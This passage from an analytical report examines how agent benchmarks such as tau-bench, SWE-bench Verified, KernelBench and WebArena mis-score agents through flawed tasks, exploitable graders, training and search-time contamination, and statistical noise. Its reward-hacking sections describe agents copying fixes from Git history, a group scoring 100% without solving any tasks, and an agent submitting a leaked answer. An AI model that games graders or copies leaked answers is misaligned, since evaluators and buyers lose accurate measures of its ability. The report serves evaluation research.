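Zhu and colleagues gave a benchmark one point for each applicable item it satisfied. Zhu, Jin and colleagues, in *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the project's website, list the results as percentages:

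| Benchmark | The agent's work | Tasks | Grading | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning contests | 90 | 100 | 92 |
| Cybench | Computer security exercises | 100 | 100 | 69 |
| GAIA | Questions that need search | 60 | 100 | 54 |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 100 | 50 | 46 |
| OSWorld | Using desktop programs | 80 | 67 | 46 |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming jobs | 80 | 50 | 54 |
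| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software | 100 | 50 | 31 |
| BIRD | Writing database queries | 60 | 50 | 46 |
| WebArena | Using simulated websites | 40 | 50 | 46 |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | 80 | 0 | 54 |

Seven of the ten benchmarks lost points on tasks, seven on grading and all ten on reporting. Only MLE-bench's designers had reported statistical significance, and only GAIA's had reported results for anything like a trivial agent, in their case a search engine.

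The percentages don't measure how wrong a benchmark's scores are, because every item counts equally. SWE-Lancer gets 80% for its tasks, yet agents had access to its test files and could score 100% without doing any of the work. Some of the points are also debatable. In the main text, Zhu and colleagues fault WebArena for using a judging model without checking its accuracy, but in the appendix they award it that point because its designers had measured the model's accuracy.

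### Passing without doing the work

Some of τ-bench's airline customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. An agent that ends the conversation at once also leaves the database unchanged, and it passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. An agent built on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that prints the entire database passes slightly more (40% and 9.6%), because for a few tasks the grader only checks whether the reply contains certain text.

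Repeating the test doesn't expose the problem. τ-bench introduced pass^k to reward reliability, but the do-nothing agent passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^k stays at 38% however large k is. A real agent's pass^k normally falls as k grows, so the do-nothing agent compares even better on this measure than on a single run.

Zhu and colleagues use this case as an example of a failure of task validity, but they score it as a fault in the grader, so τ-bench still gets 100 for task validity. Either view is defensible, because one could fix the problem by replacing the tasks or by having the grader check that the agent looked up the booking and explained the refusal.

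To create SWE-bench Verified, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks, flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and discarded 68.3%, according to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) in *Veritas*. The benchmark's 500 tasks came from the rest. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong patches.

Zhu and colleagues give an example from seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, whose curve-fitting function couldn't handle missing values. IBM's SWE-1.0 agent wrote a patch that drops missing x values and missing y values separately, which passed because x and y are missing from the same rows in the test. But if x is missing in row 3 and y in row 7, the patch pairs the values between those rows wrongly. The two lists still have the same length, so the function fits a curve to the bad data without any warning.

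The weak tests raised agents' scores by only about 2%, but they put 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places in doubt. Many agents had nearly equal scores, so a small correction reordered them. (In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues give 24.4% for the smaller SWE-bench Lite and 40.9% for Verified, but they seem to have swapped the two figures.)

KernelBench's errors were much larger. Its grader runs the model's code and a reference program on the same random inputs and compares the outputs. The inputs vary only in their values, not in their shape or memory layout, so code that would fail on other shapes can pass. The output of some tested functions also barely depends on the input. One function applies softmax, which turns n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and then takes their mean. The mean is always 1/n, so a program that just returns 1/n would match the reference.

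Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by having OpenAI's o3-mini write extra tests, checking them by hand, and running them on programs that another research group had published. The original grader had overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### When the grader rejects good work

WebArena's grading accepts some wrong answers and rejects some correct ones. In one task, the agent was asked how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the judging model accepted the agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, 53 in total. The judge also accepted empty replies when the correct response was that no answer exists. Zhu and colleagues estimate that wrongly accepted answers raised scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

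Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, checked 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case on which the models disagreed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a correct result, and in seven the task was broken.

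On WebArena, the reviewers found that five of 23 runs graded as failures were really successes. In one, the agent had correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top posts. On WorkArena, where the grader checks records in a business system directly, they found no errors among 24 failures. The samples are small, and the WebArena error rate of 21.7% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10% to 42%. The audit covered only failures, so it can't reveal runs wrongly graded as successes.

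Still, the effect could be large. If an agent scores 40% and a fifth of its recorded failures are grader errors, correcting them raises its score to 52%. That increase would outweigh the inflation Zhu and colleagues found, so WebArena's scores may well be too low on balance.

Some researchers correct grading errors themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, reports that the agent's developers fixed 71 mislabelled WebArena tasks and used language models to compare answers. They also ran the test without the manual fixes. This safeguard is important because developers are more likely to notice errors that lowered their own agent's score.

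*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. Human reviewers check every failure, change a verdict only when they can document the evidence, and publish the original score next to the corrected one. They don't review successes in this step, so the corrected score can't be lower than the original.

### Language models as judges

Fixed checks cost little and give the same result every time, but the people who write them have to anticipate every correct answer. A model used as a grader can recognise a correct answer in unfamiliar wording, but it costs more and its results vary somewhat between runs. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, uses fixed checks wherever possible and leaves only two subjective goals to a model. Its fixed checks agreed with the model 99.87% of the time, though the paper describes its tasks as having little ambiguity.

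How well a model judges an agent depends heavily on the evidence it is given. *RealClawBench* (2026), which uses tasks from real programming sessions, tested two model judges. One saw only the agent's output, while the other also saw summaries of the agent's tool use, the results of fixed checks and other evidence from the run. The rates below compare both judges' verdicts with human verdicts.

| Error | Output only | Full evidence |
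|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly reports the task as done | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| Judge wrongly reports the task as not done | 64.9% | 12.3% |

A judge can also collect evidence itself. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave judging models tools for searching the web and inspecting the files, databases and programs that an agent had worked on. These judges had an average F1 score of 0.72 over 516 trajectories, 0.13 higher than judges without tools. The judges were small or inexpensive models from 2025, and stronger ones might do better. But an F1 score of 0.72 is too low to show which of two closely matched agents is better.

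A third approach is to have a model write a fixed check for each task. Zhang and colleagues built a scaffold for this, Veritas, and compared its checks with official verdicts they had first tested for errors. On τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agreement corrected for chance was 0.79 out of 1. On Terminal-Bench, the model-written checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. When the checks erred, they mostly rejected correct work, while the official graders more often accepted wrong work.

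### Repairs

Zhu and some of the same colleagues had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. When they applied the checklist to it, they found two serious faults. For one type of attack, the grader checked the database's log for a certain command, but the command could appear there without having run. This inflated success rates by 32.5 points. For another, the researchers became suspicious because agents passed every trial run. The agents could reach a supposedly forbidden server by an unintended route, and closing that route lowered success rates by 10%.

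Other benchmarks have been repaired after outside audits. Zhang and colleagues list new versions of τ-bench (March 2026), Terminal-Bench (May) and SWE-bench Pro (September). OSWorld also has a corrected version, after changes to live websites broke some of its tasks. OpenAI has stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

A new version of a benchmark can keep an old fault. Zhang and colleagues tested the graders for 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench and found that an agent could still earn full marks on 23 airline tasks by doing nothing. They also altered correct solutions by leaving out a step or changing one detail. On 33 other tasks, the grader accepted at least one of these incorrect solutions and rejected only 53% of them on average. The graders worked properly on 89 tasks.

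### AgentBench under the checklist

Zhu and colleagues did not include AgentBench among the ten benchmarks they audited. The judgements below are this report's own, based on comparing AgentBench's documentation with the checklist, without any new runs.

In AgentBench's database environment, a single malformed reply ends the attempt. The checklist allows strict formats if the prompt specifies them, as AgentBench's does, so the grader passes on this point. But the rule weakens task validity, because a model that can write the right SQL statement may still fail on the format. Allowing one retry would fix much of this.

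GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the lateral thinking puzzles and people checked its verdicts, which satisfies part of the item on judges. But the documentation reports no test of whether a player could manipulate the judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged its own play. These weaknesses matter more here because the puzzles carry so much weight in the overall score.

Two other environments would lose points. In the operating-system tasks, at least one reference command gave a wrong answer, and agents could alter the container in which those reference commands ran. The Inspect Evals re-implementation corrects both faults. In the web-browsing tasks, a step counts only if it matches what a particular person did, so an equally good route to the same result fails.

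AgentBench does well on some items, such as keeping its environments fixed and publishing its code. But it fails the item on keeping some tasks private, because its test set is public.

### Graders that can be exploited and scores that were

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the grader or environment instead of doing the task. In 2026, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, scanned leading agent benchmarks for exploitable weaknesses, work described in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Zhang and colleagues report that the group scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The exploits worked because the official graders relied on results that an agent could influence.

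This is strong evidence that the graders were insecure, but it isn't evidence that any published score was false. The same is true of SWE-Lancer, where Zhu and colleagues showed what an agent could do but did not report any agent doing it.

For KernelBench and SWE-bench Verified, researchers re-examined work that real agents had submitted and found wrong answers that had passed, so some published results were inflated. A wrong answer can pass without reward hacking. The seaborn patch, for example, looks like an ordinary programming mistake that the test missed.

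Measuring how often agents actually exploit graders requires reading their trajectories. The search of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs found some cases, but it gives no reliable overall rate because people checked only what a language model had flagged. The audits by Zhu and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues don't give a rate either, because they measured grader errors regardless of what the agent was trying to do.

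The rate probably also depends on how developers trained the model. If a flawed grader supplies the rewards, training reinforces whatever passes, including exploits. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to check graders before using them to improve agents. A rate measured on last year's models may therefore not hold for this year's.

### An auditor that is itself an agent

Zhu and colleagues audited ten benchmarks by hand. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, audited 168 with a system called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects a benchmark's instructions, files and tests, and another then looks for faults in the instructions, the environment and the grading. For the main audit, they used Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. A fault is major if it makes the task unsolvable, such as when a task requires the agent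 to inspect a project's history with a program that isn't installed.

The system flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults was 13.2% in mathematics, 20.6% in tasks for agents and tool use, and 42.2% in safety tests, where graders often have to assess open-ended answers.

These are a model's findings, and some are wrong. Experts reviewed 56 of the major ones, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the major findings, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault instead of 25.7%. This estimate is rough because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks and many tasks had several findings.

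A better test is whether the system finds faults that other people discovered independently. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed corrections to 22 tasks without seeing the audit. Wang and colleagues counted 21 distinct faults that these corrections addressed, excluding routine fixes. Their system had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

For some benchmarks, the auditor also read recordings of agents' attempts, which exposed problems that appear only when a task runs. In SWE-bench Verified, experts fully confirmed 23 of 25 major findings from this kind of audit. When the auditor read only the files, it caught about half of the major faults that it found with the recordings.

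An automated audit of this quality is useful for deciding which tasks a person should examine. About a quarter of its major findings were not fully confirmed, so it isn't good enough to delete tasks unsupervised.

### Building the company before the task

A test can leave out part of the job even when the task is solvable and the grader is accurate. Office benchmarks, for example, often give the agent a handful of files that the task's author chose, while an employee has to find the right files among hundreds.

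Hua and Lian (2026), in *WorkWorlds*, compared the files available to an employee with those a conventional benchmark would supply for a task. They used a real company's records to build a fictional pharmaceutical company before adding any tasks. Each employee's position and the date determine which files are visible, and two positions have access to 775 files. Two industry experts then wrote eight tasks from real events. For each task, each expert also selected the files that a conventional benchmark would supply, typically nine.

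Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol did every task under both conditions, in 192 runs. The budget, instructions and grader were the same.

| | All the employee's files | An expert's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Grading criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Necessary evidence read | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed after reading the evidence | 84.2% | 82.7% |
| Files and records read per run | 28.6 | 15.2 |

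Nearly all of the gap comes from finding the evidence. With all the files available, agents passed 84.2% of criteria when they had read the evidence and about 23% when they hadn't. Had they found it as often as they did in the experts' selections, they would have passed

0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23% ≈ 78%

which is slightly more than they managed with the selected files. A benchmark that hands over the right documents therefore tests how well an agent uses evidence and largely skips the search. If its designers claim to measure office work, it fails on task validity, because an agent that is poor at searching can still do well.

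Having experts select the files can also make a task harder. In one task, about defending a validation, agents found the evidence equally often under both conditions, but the share of criteria they passed was 13 points lower with the experts' files. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out records needed to interpret the evidence. Switching between the two experts' selections for the same task changed the pass rate by 6.6 points on average.

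The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, all from one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. Agents unsurprisingly do better when somebody has already found the documents, but this had been easy to ignore in a benchmark score.

### Whether flawed benchmarks still rank agents correctly

One defence of flawed benchmarks is that users mostly want to know which agent is better, and that errors affecting everyone equally don't change the order. This is sound as far as it goes. Suppose an agent really does a share p of the tasks, and the grader accepts a share a of failures and rejects a share b of successes. The recorded score is then

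r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

As long as a + b is less than 1, a higher p gives a higher r. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.15, an agent that completes 50% of the tasks scores 45%, and one that completes 45% scores 41%. The gap between them shrinks from five points to four, but their order stays the same.

The argument fails when a and b differ between agents. If the second agent writes its answers in the form the grader expects, its b might be only 0.02. It then scores about 47% and ranks above the first agent, although it completes fewer tasks. AgentBench's database environment could easily produce this effect, since the models differed widely in how well they followed the required format.

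τ-bench is an even clearer counterexample, because there the do-nothing agent ranked above one built on GPT-4o. Nobody would buy the do-nothing agent, but real agents also differ in how readily they refuse or give up, and the airline tasks reward those that do so more often.

Even errors that affect all systems equally make close rankings less certain, because they shrink the differences in score but not the chance variation. Zhu and colleagues estimated this effect for BIRD, where a check of 500 tasks had found that 11.65% of the reference answers were wrong. After they allowed for these errors and for chance, any of the top 13 systems could have been the best, although their recorded scores ranged from 69.0% to 74.9%. GPT-4, which scored 46.4%, ranked 52nd and could not have ranked higher than 50th.

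The changes in SWE-bench Verified's top 50 fit the same pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that rankings shifted when they removed the tasks their system flagged, but this is weaker evidence, because removing any large group of tasks can reorder models with similar scores.

In WorkWorlds, the three agents kept their overall order whichever files they received, but Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.6 fell from 14.2 points with all the files to 7.7 with only the files experts selected. The best agent also changed in three of the eight tasks. A buyer who saw only the second result would underestimate how much better Opus 5 was at finding the relevant files.

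So the defence holds for large gaps between agents that behave similarly, but it is weak for agents ranked next to each other on a leaderboard. It also doesn't help anyone who needs to know how good an agent is in absolute terms. An airline that wants 90% of its customers' requests handled correctly can't tell whether an agent will meet that target from a benchmark on which an agent that does nothing scores 38%.

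## Contamination: answers learned in training or found during the test

A score is misleading if the agent already had the answer, even when the task is solvable and the grader is accurate. In the 2022 HELM paper, Liang and colleagues acknowledged "a limited understanding" of how contaminated the 30 models they tested were and how far this undermined the results. They knew almost nothing about the training data of some models.

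The models HELM tested only answered questions, so they could have seen the answers only in training. An agent may also find the answers during the test, in the files of its test environment if it can run commands, or on a public page if it can search the web. Its score can therefore be contaminated even if the developer kept the test out of the training data.

### HELM's list of exposed models

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues listed the evidence of contamination they could find. They counted a model as contaminated if it had trained on the test items or, even deliberately, on similar data from the same source. They included similar data because HELM measures what a model can do after five examples, and a model already trained on thousands of similar questions has an advantage. "Strong" contamination means extensive exposure to such data, and "weak" means exposure to a small fraction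 of it.

| Models | Tests affected | Contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Anthropic's, BLOOM and both OPT models | The Pile, a large collection of text | Strong |
| T0++ | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, CNN/DailyMail, XSUM, IMDB | Strong |
| Ten OpenAI models | NaturalQuestions (both versions), QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA | Weak |

The other ten models are not on the list, but they may still have been exposed to test data. Seven of them came from Cohere and AI21 Labs, which had not disclosed their training data. T0++ appears the most contaminated on the core scenarios partly because its developers had published which datasets they used. The evidence for six of the OpenAI models is indirect, since they descend from GPT-3, whose paper reports some overlap with the tests. The appendix gives no estimate of how many points any of this exposure added.

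### SWE-bench Verified, 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch without seeing the tests that grade it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after the repair, and others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the 500 tasks that remained after developers screened out the flawed ones they found.

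This design gives realistic tasks, but contamination is hard to avoid because the bug reports, human fixes and release notes describing those fixes were on the public web before anyone turned them into a test.

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

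This figure is a share of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. OpenAI did not audit the other 362, so the true share could be higher. Even 16.4% is well above the 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report doesn't mention, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task description. The remaining seven had other faults. An agent that solved every other task and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, so the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond 80.9%.

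The flawed tasks were useful for detecting contamination, because passing them can require knowledge that the task doesn't supply. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, a Django task, require a new parameter called `edit_only`. The task doesn't explicitly ask for it, but the parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's reasoning, which correctly placed its introduction around Django 4.1.

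Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month improvement in scores that prompted the audit. Memory may not explain all of them, since a model can sometimes guess a likely name. But memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks, where a remembered fix can look the same as an original one.

### Asking models what they remember

OpenAI then tested directly whether models had memorised the tasks. It used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each task's description, solution and tests, and up to 15 turns to draw out details. One judging model rated how much new information the replies contained. When a reply looked strongly contaminated, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

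All three models could reproduce specific material from at least some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini described a bug in Django's rules for usernames and gave the exact fix. Given part of a sentence from another Django task, GPT-5.2 named the function to change and the condition to add, including a check on the password that wasn't in the hint.

The published example from Claude Opus 4.5 is less convincing. The model recited a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, but the fix deleted those lines, so every agent attempting the task can read them in the old code. The reply shows that the model remembered Astropy's source code and could tell which lines the question was about, but it doesn't clearly show that the model remembered the fix.

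OpenAI published examples but no per-model rates, so the test doesn't show how much of the benchmark each model had memorised. Details that emerge after 15 turns of prompting may never come up in normal work, and a model that can't recite a fix may still be biased towards it. OpenAI also reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but gives no figure.

Another method compares tasks from before and after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the older tasks and 45% of the newer ones. The newer tasks might just be harder, so researchers need a second model whose training data covers both periods. If the second model scores 62% and 58%, the estimated effect of contamination is

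(60 − 45) − (62 − 58) = 11 points

The estimate assumes that the second model had equal exposure to both sets. This is doubtful, because a recent fix has had less time to spread to other websites. For SWE-bench Verified, the comparison is impossible with any recent model, since every task dates from 2023 or earlier.

Even a recent test may predate some of a model's training data. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The competition took place in February 2025, and the model's public training data runs to May of that year. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model warns that contamination may have inflated the result.

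OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The decision seems right even though nobody knows how many points came from memorized answers. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on the benchmark and its predecessor 80.9%, while on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 the newer model scored 65.4% and the older one 59.8%. Whatever the reason, a benchmark that can't separate two such models is of little use for comparing the most capable ones.

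### Fixes left in the repository

A SWE-bench task is meant to give the agent a software project as it was just before a bug was fixed. But software projects keep their history in a system called Git, and a copy made years later also contains later changes, including the fix. Unless the benchmark's designers remove those changes, an agent can find the official solution in the history and copy it.

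The best evidence of this problem comes from SWE-bench Verified's successors. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI company Poolside, reports it in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, after others had found it in SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Multilingual had a milder form, because its designers had removed the other branches of development but left version labels that could lead to later code. SWE-PolyBench's designers had fixed the ready-made environments they published, but not the code for building new ones.

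Trajectories are good evidence of whether an agent looked up a fix, because they record the commands it used. In *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified four main ways agents got around the intended limits of SWE-bench Pro, including searching the project's history. Some models went straight to the change that contained the fix and produced a correct patch with almost no exploration of the code. This doesn't prove that the success was undeserved, because the agent might have solved the task anyway, and engineers also look at a project's history in their ordinary work.

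Rerunning a benchmark with the leaks closed gives a better idea of how much they raised scores. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, built a stricter harness that replaces the project's history with a single starting point and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks internet access, except to approved sites for installing software packages. Cursor reran SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual this way and reports a growing gap between these scores and the standard ones. Even a modest gap matters on SWE-bench Pro, where top models score between 49% and 79% and gains of under ten points influence product decisions.

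Some of the gap may come from the restrictions themselves. Cursor's method removes the entire history, including old entries that can explain why the code is written as it is. Blocking the internet also removes documentation that a programmer would normally consult. Deleting only the changes made after the task's date would be fairer to the agent, though it takes more care. Neither approach prevents a model from using a fix it remembers from training, and reading the trajectory won't reliably reveal this either.

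### Answers found by searching the web

In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three sets of questions. They checked the agents' sources for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets.

| Test | Questions where an agent retrieved a copy |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions by experts) | 3.4% |
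| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 1.0–1.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.9–4.2% |

In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of Humanity's Last Exam that a third party had uploaded, and submitted the answer it had found.

Han and colleagues repeated the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, because the other questions may be easier or harder and so don't make a fair comparison. Accuracy fell by about 15%. Only 3.4% of Humanity's Last Exam was affected, so this would change the overall score by about half a point at most. That is small for most purposes, but the leading models on this test are sometimes only a point or two apart.

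Blocking one site leaves copies on other sites. When the researchers allowed only pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA also fell, which suggests that later pages were helping. But some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and the date filter could miss pages with no recorded date. The 3.4% rate also depends on the search tool, as agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

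A search result can link to a benchmark without revealing an answer. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish search results that point to benchmark material, pages that contain the question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer. They detected the links by URL patterns, the questions by text overlap and the answers with a judging model. On one dataset, the judging model found 83.3% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

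Their main tests used an open agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the answer to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites have copied, and to between 1% and 8% in the others. Links alone had no consistent effect, and on two of the six sets the agent did worse on questions where they appeared. Finding an answer had a large effect. On MedMCQA, the agent's tentative answer was right 19% of the time before it found the published one and 79% of the time afterwards. (The first figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers counted turns with no tentative answer as wrong.)

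Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions where no suspicious link appeared, 20.8%. But the two scores cover different sets of questions, and the agent found the answer to only three of the 149. If it had got all three wrong without those answers, its overall score would have been 22.8%, so published answers raised the score by at most two points.

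Frequent leaks can also have little effect on the score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It got 99 right with web search and 97 without. With this many leaks, the test no longer measures research ability, but subtracting 60 points from the score would be wrong.

A simpler check looks for shared runs of words. *Agent2World* (2025) presents a team of agents that writes simulated environments, including one agent that searches the web. It reports that, for 50 tasks from two benchmarks, the retrieved pages and the reference solutions shared no run of ten words. This check is easy to run and rules out word-for-word copying, but it would miss a page that explains the solution in different words.

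### BrowseComp with one agent and with several

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions ask for obscure facts, so blocking web search would defeat the purpose of the test. In March 2026 Anthropic corrected its scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved detection system found more "unintended solutions", in which an agent got the answer from leaked material instead of researching it. Anthropic made similar corrections for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

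| Model and set-up | Cases flagged | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 3 | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 11 | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 9 | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 11 | 82.62% | 82.07% |

With Opus, the group had flagged cases on 0.87% of questions, nearly four times the single agent's 0.24%. That fits with groups running more searches, but with Sonnet the difference was only 0.87% to 0.71%. The single-agent figures count only cases that the earlier system had missed, so none of these percentages should be taken as a total rate. The flagged cases are too few to show that groups are generally more prone to contamination.

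Anthropic also corrected the two set-ups differently. It marked the single agents' flagged answers as wrong, but let the groups try again after blocking the leaks. The Opus group again answered eight of its 11 questions correctly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the group would have scored 85.94% and led the single agent by 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning is the better method, since an agent that finds a leak might have succeeded without it, but a fair comparison would treat both set-ups the same way.

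### What the remedies cost

**Private tests** protect against all three routes if the answers never become public, but outsiders can't check them for faults. AgentBench's wrong reference command for counting hidden files was found in public code. Readers also have to trust a company that ranks models on its own private tasks. Cursor, which argues for private code repositories and offers its own CursorBench as an example, has a commercial interest in the results.

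An independent organisation can hold the tasks instead. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, tested Opus 4.6 on its private set of visual puzzles and reported a score of 69.17% on the harder version. This reduces the conflict of interest, although everyone then depends on one organisation's work. The questions still aren't fully protected, because testing a model normally involves sending them to its developer's servers.

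Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) drew the 1,865 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro* from private commercial code and from open-source projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone distributing a modified version to share it on the same terms. Companies may prefer not to train on copyleft code, but the licences don't stop them from collecting it. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's post *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

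When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation than for SWE-bench Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix. *AgentSeal*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, found that 12 directly overlapped with a known collection of training code and that material from 234 had undated public copies. The undated copies are weak evidence of contamination because they may have appeared after a model's training ended.

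The benchmark guarded fairly well against answers learned in training, but its repository history still allowed agents to find answers during the test. Hanks's *SWE-bench Pro*, an article from the coding-tool company Verdent, reports that OpenAI later audited the public tasks and stopped recommending the benchmark.

**Fresh tasks** avoid contamination through training, but only until newer models train on them. SWE-rebench, for example, keeps collecting recent problems from public software projects, and anyone can inspect its tasks. Scores from different months aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. To see whether a newer model is better, the organisers have to rerun old models on the new tasks, which costs money, and developers may have withdrawn the old models.

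**Canary strings** are unique sequences of characters that designers put in a test's files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. They take almost no effort to add, and the test can stay public. A model that can recite the string has probably seen a file containing it. But the method relies on developers to do the filtering, and it misses any question copied without the string. It would have done little to protect SWE-bench, because the solutions were already in the projects' own code.

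Blocking sites reduces leaks during web searches, but no blocklist is complete, and blocking a site such as GitHub also removes useful pages. If each developer uses its own list, their agents can search different sets of pages. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic published its blocklist and had a model review every trajectory and people check the cases it flagged. Others can use the same list, but they can't see whether the reviewers missed anything.

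Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents. This is the fairest way to compare agents, and it prevents them from finding new leaks. However, it doesn't test how they handle the open web, and the designers have to make sure the collection contains no answers. Valyu, a research agent that appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions but a 78% leak rate on another test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

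AgentBench kept its test answers private in 2023, but three of its environments (household tasks, shopping and web browsing) came from existing public benchmarks. A model could therefore have seen the originals in training even if it had never seen AgentBench's version. The researchers published the test set in 2024, which ended this limited protection.

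## Whether results can be repeated

Two groups can test the same model and publish different scores even when the tasks are sound, the grader is accurate and no answers have leaked. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for apparently the same model differed by about ten points. They spent an afternoon reading both reports and the benchmark's code and still didn't know which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the version label of the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

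### The choice of tasks

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of all the tasks its designers might have chosen. If an agent succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its success rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPT-4 succeeded on 78% of AgentBench's 50 household tasks, which gives a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) = 0.059, or 5.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 11.5 points, so it runs from 66.5% to 89.5%. Four times as many tasks would only halve the standard error. The formula assumes each task is an independent random draw. If several tasks come from the same template, the true error is larger.

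Comparing two agents on the same tasks calls for a different calculation. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 tasks and agent B solves 50. If each had its own set of 100 tasks, the standard error of the ten-point difference would be 7 points, and A's lead could easily be chance. When they share the tasks, only those that one agent solves and the other doesn't help to separate them. With b tasks that only A solves and c that only B solves, the difference is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

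SE = (1/n) √( b + c − (b − c)²/n )

The same totals of 60 and 50 can arise in very different ways:

| | Agents solve mostly the same tasks | Agents' successes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve | 48 | 30 |
| Only A solves | 12 | 30 |
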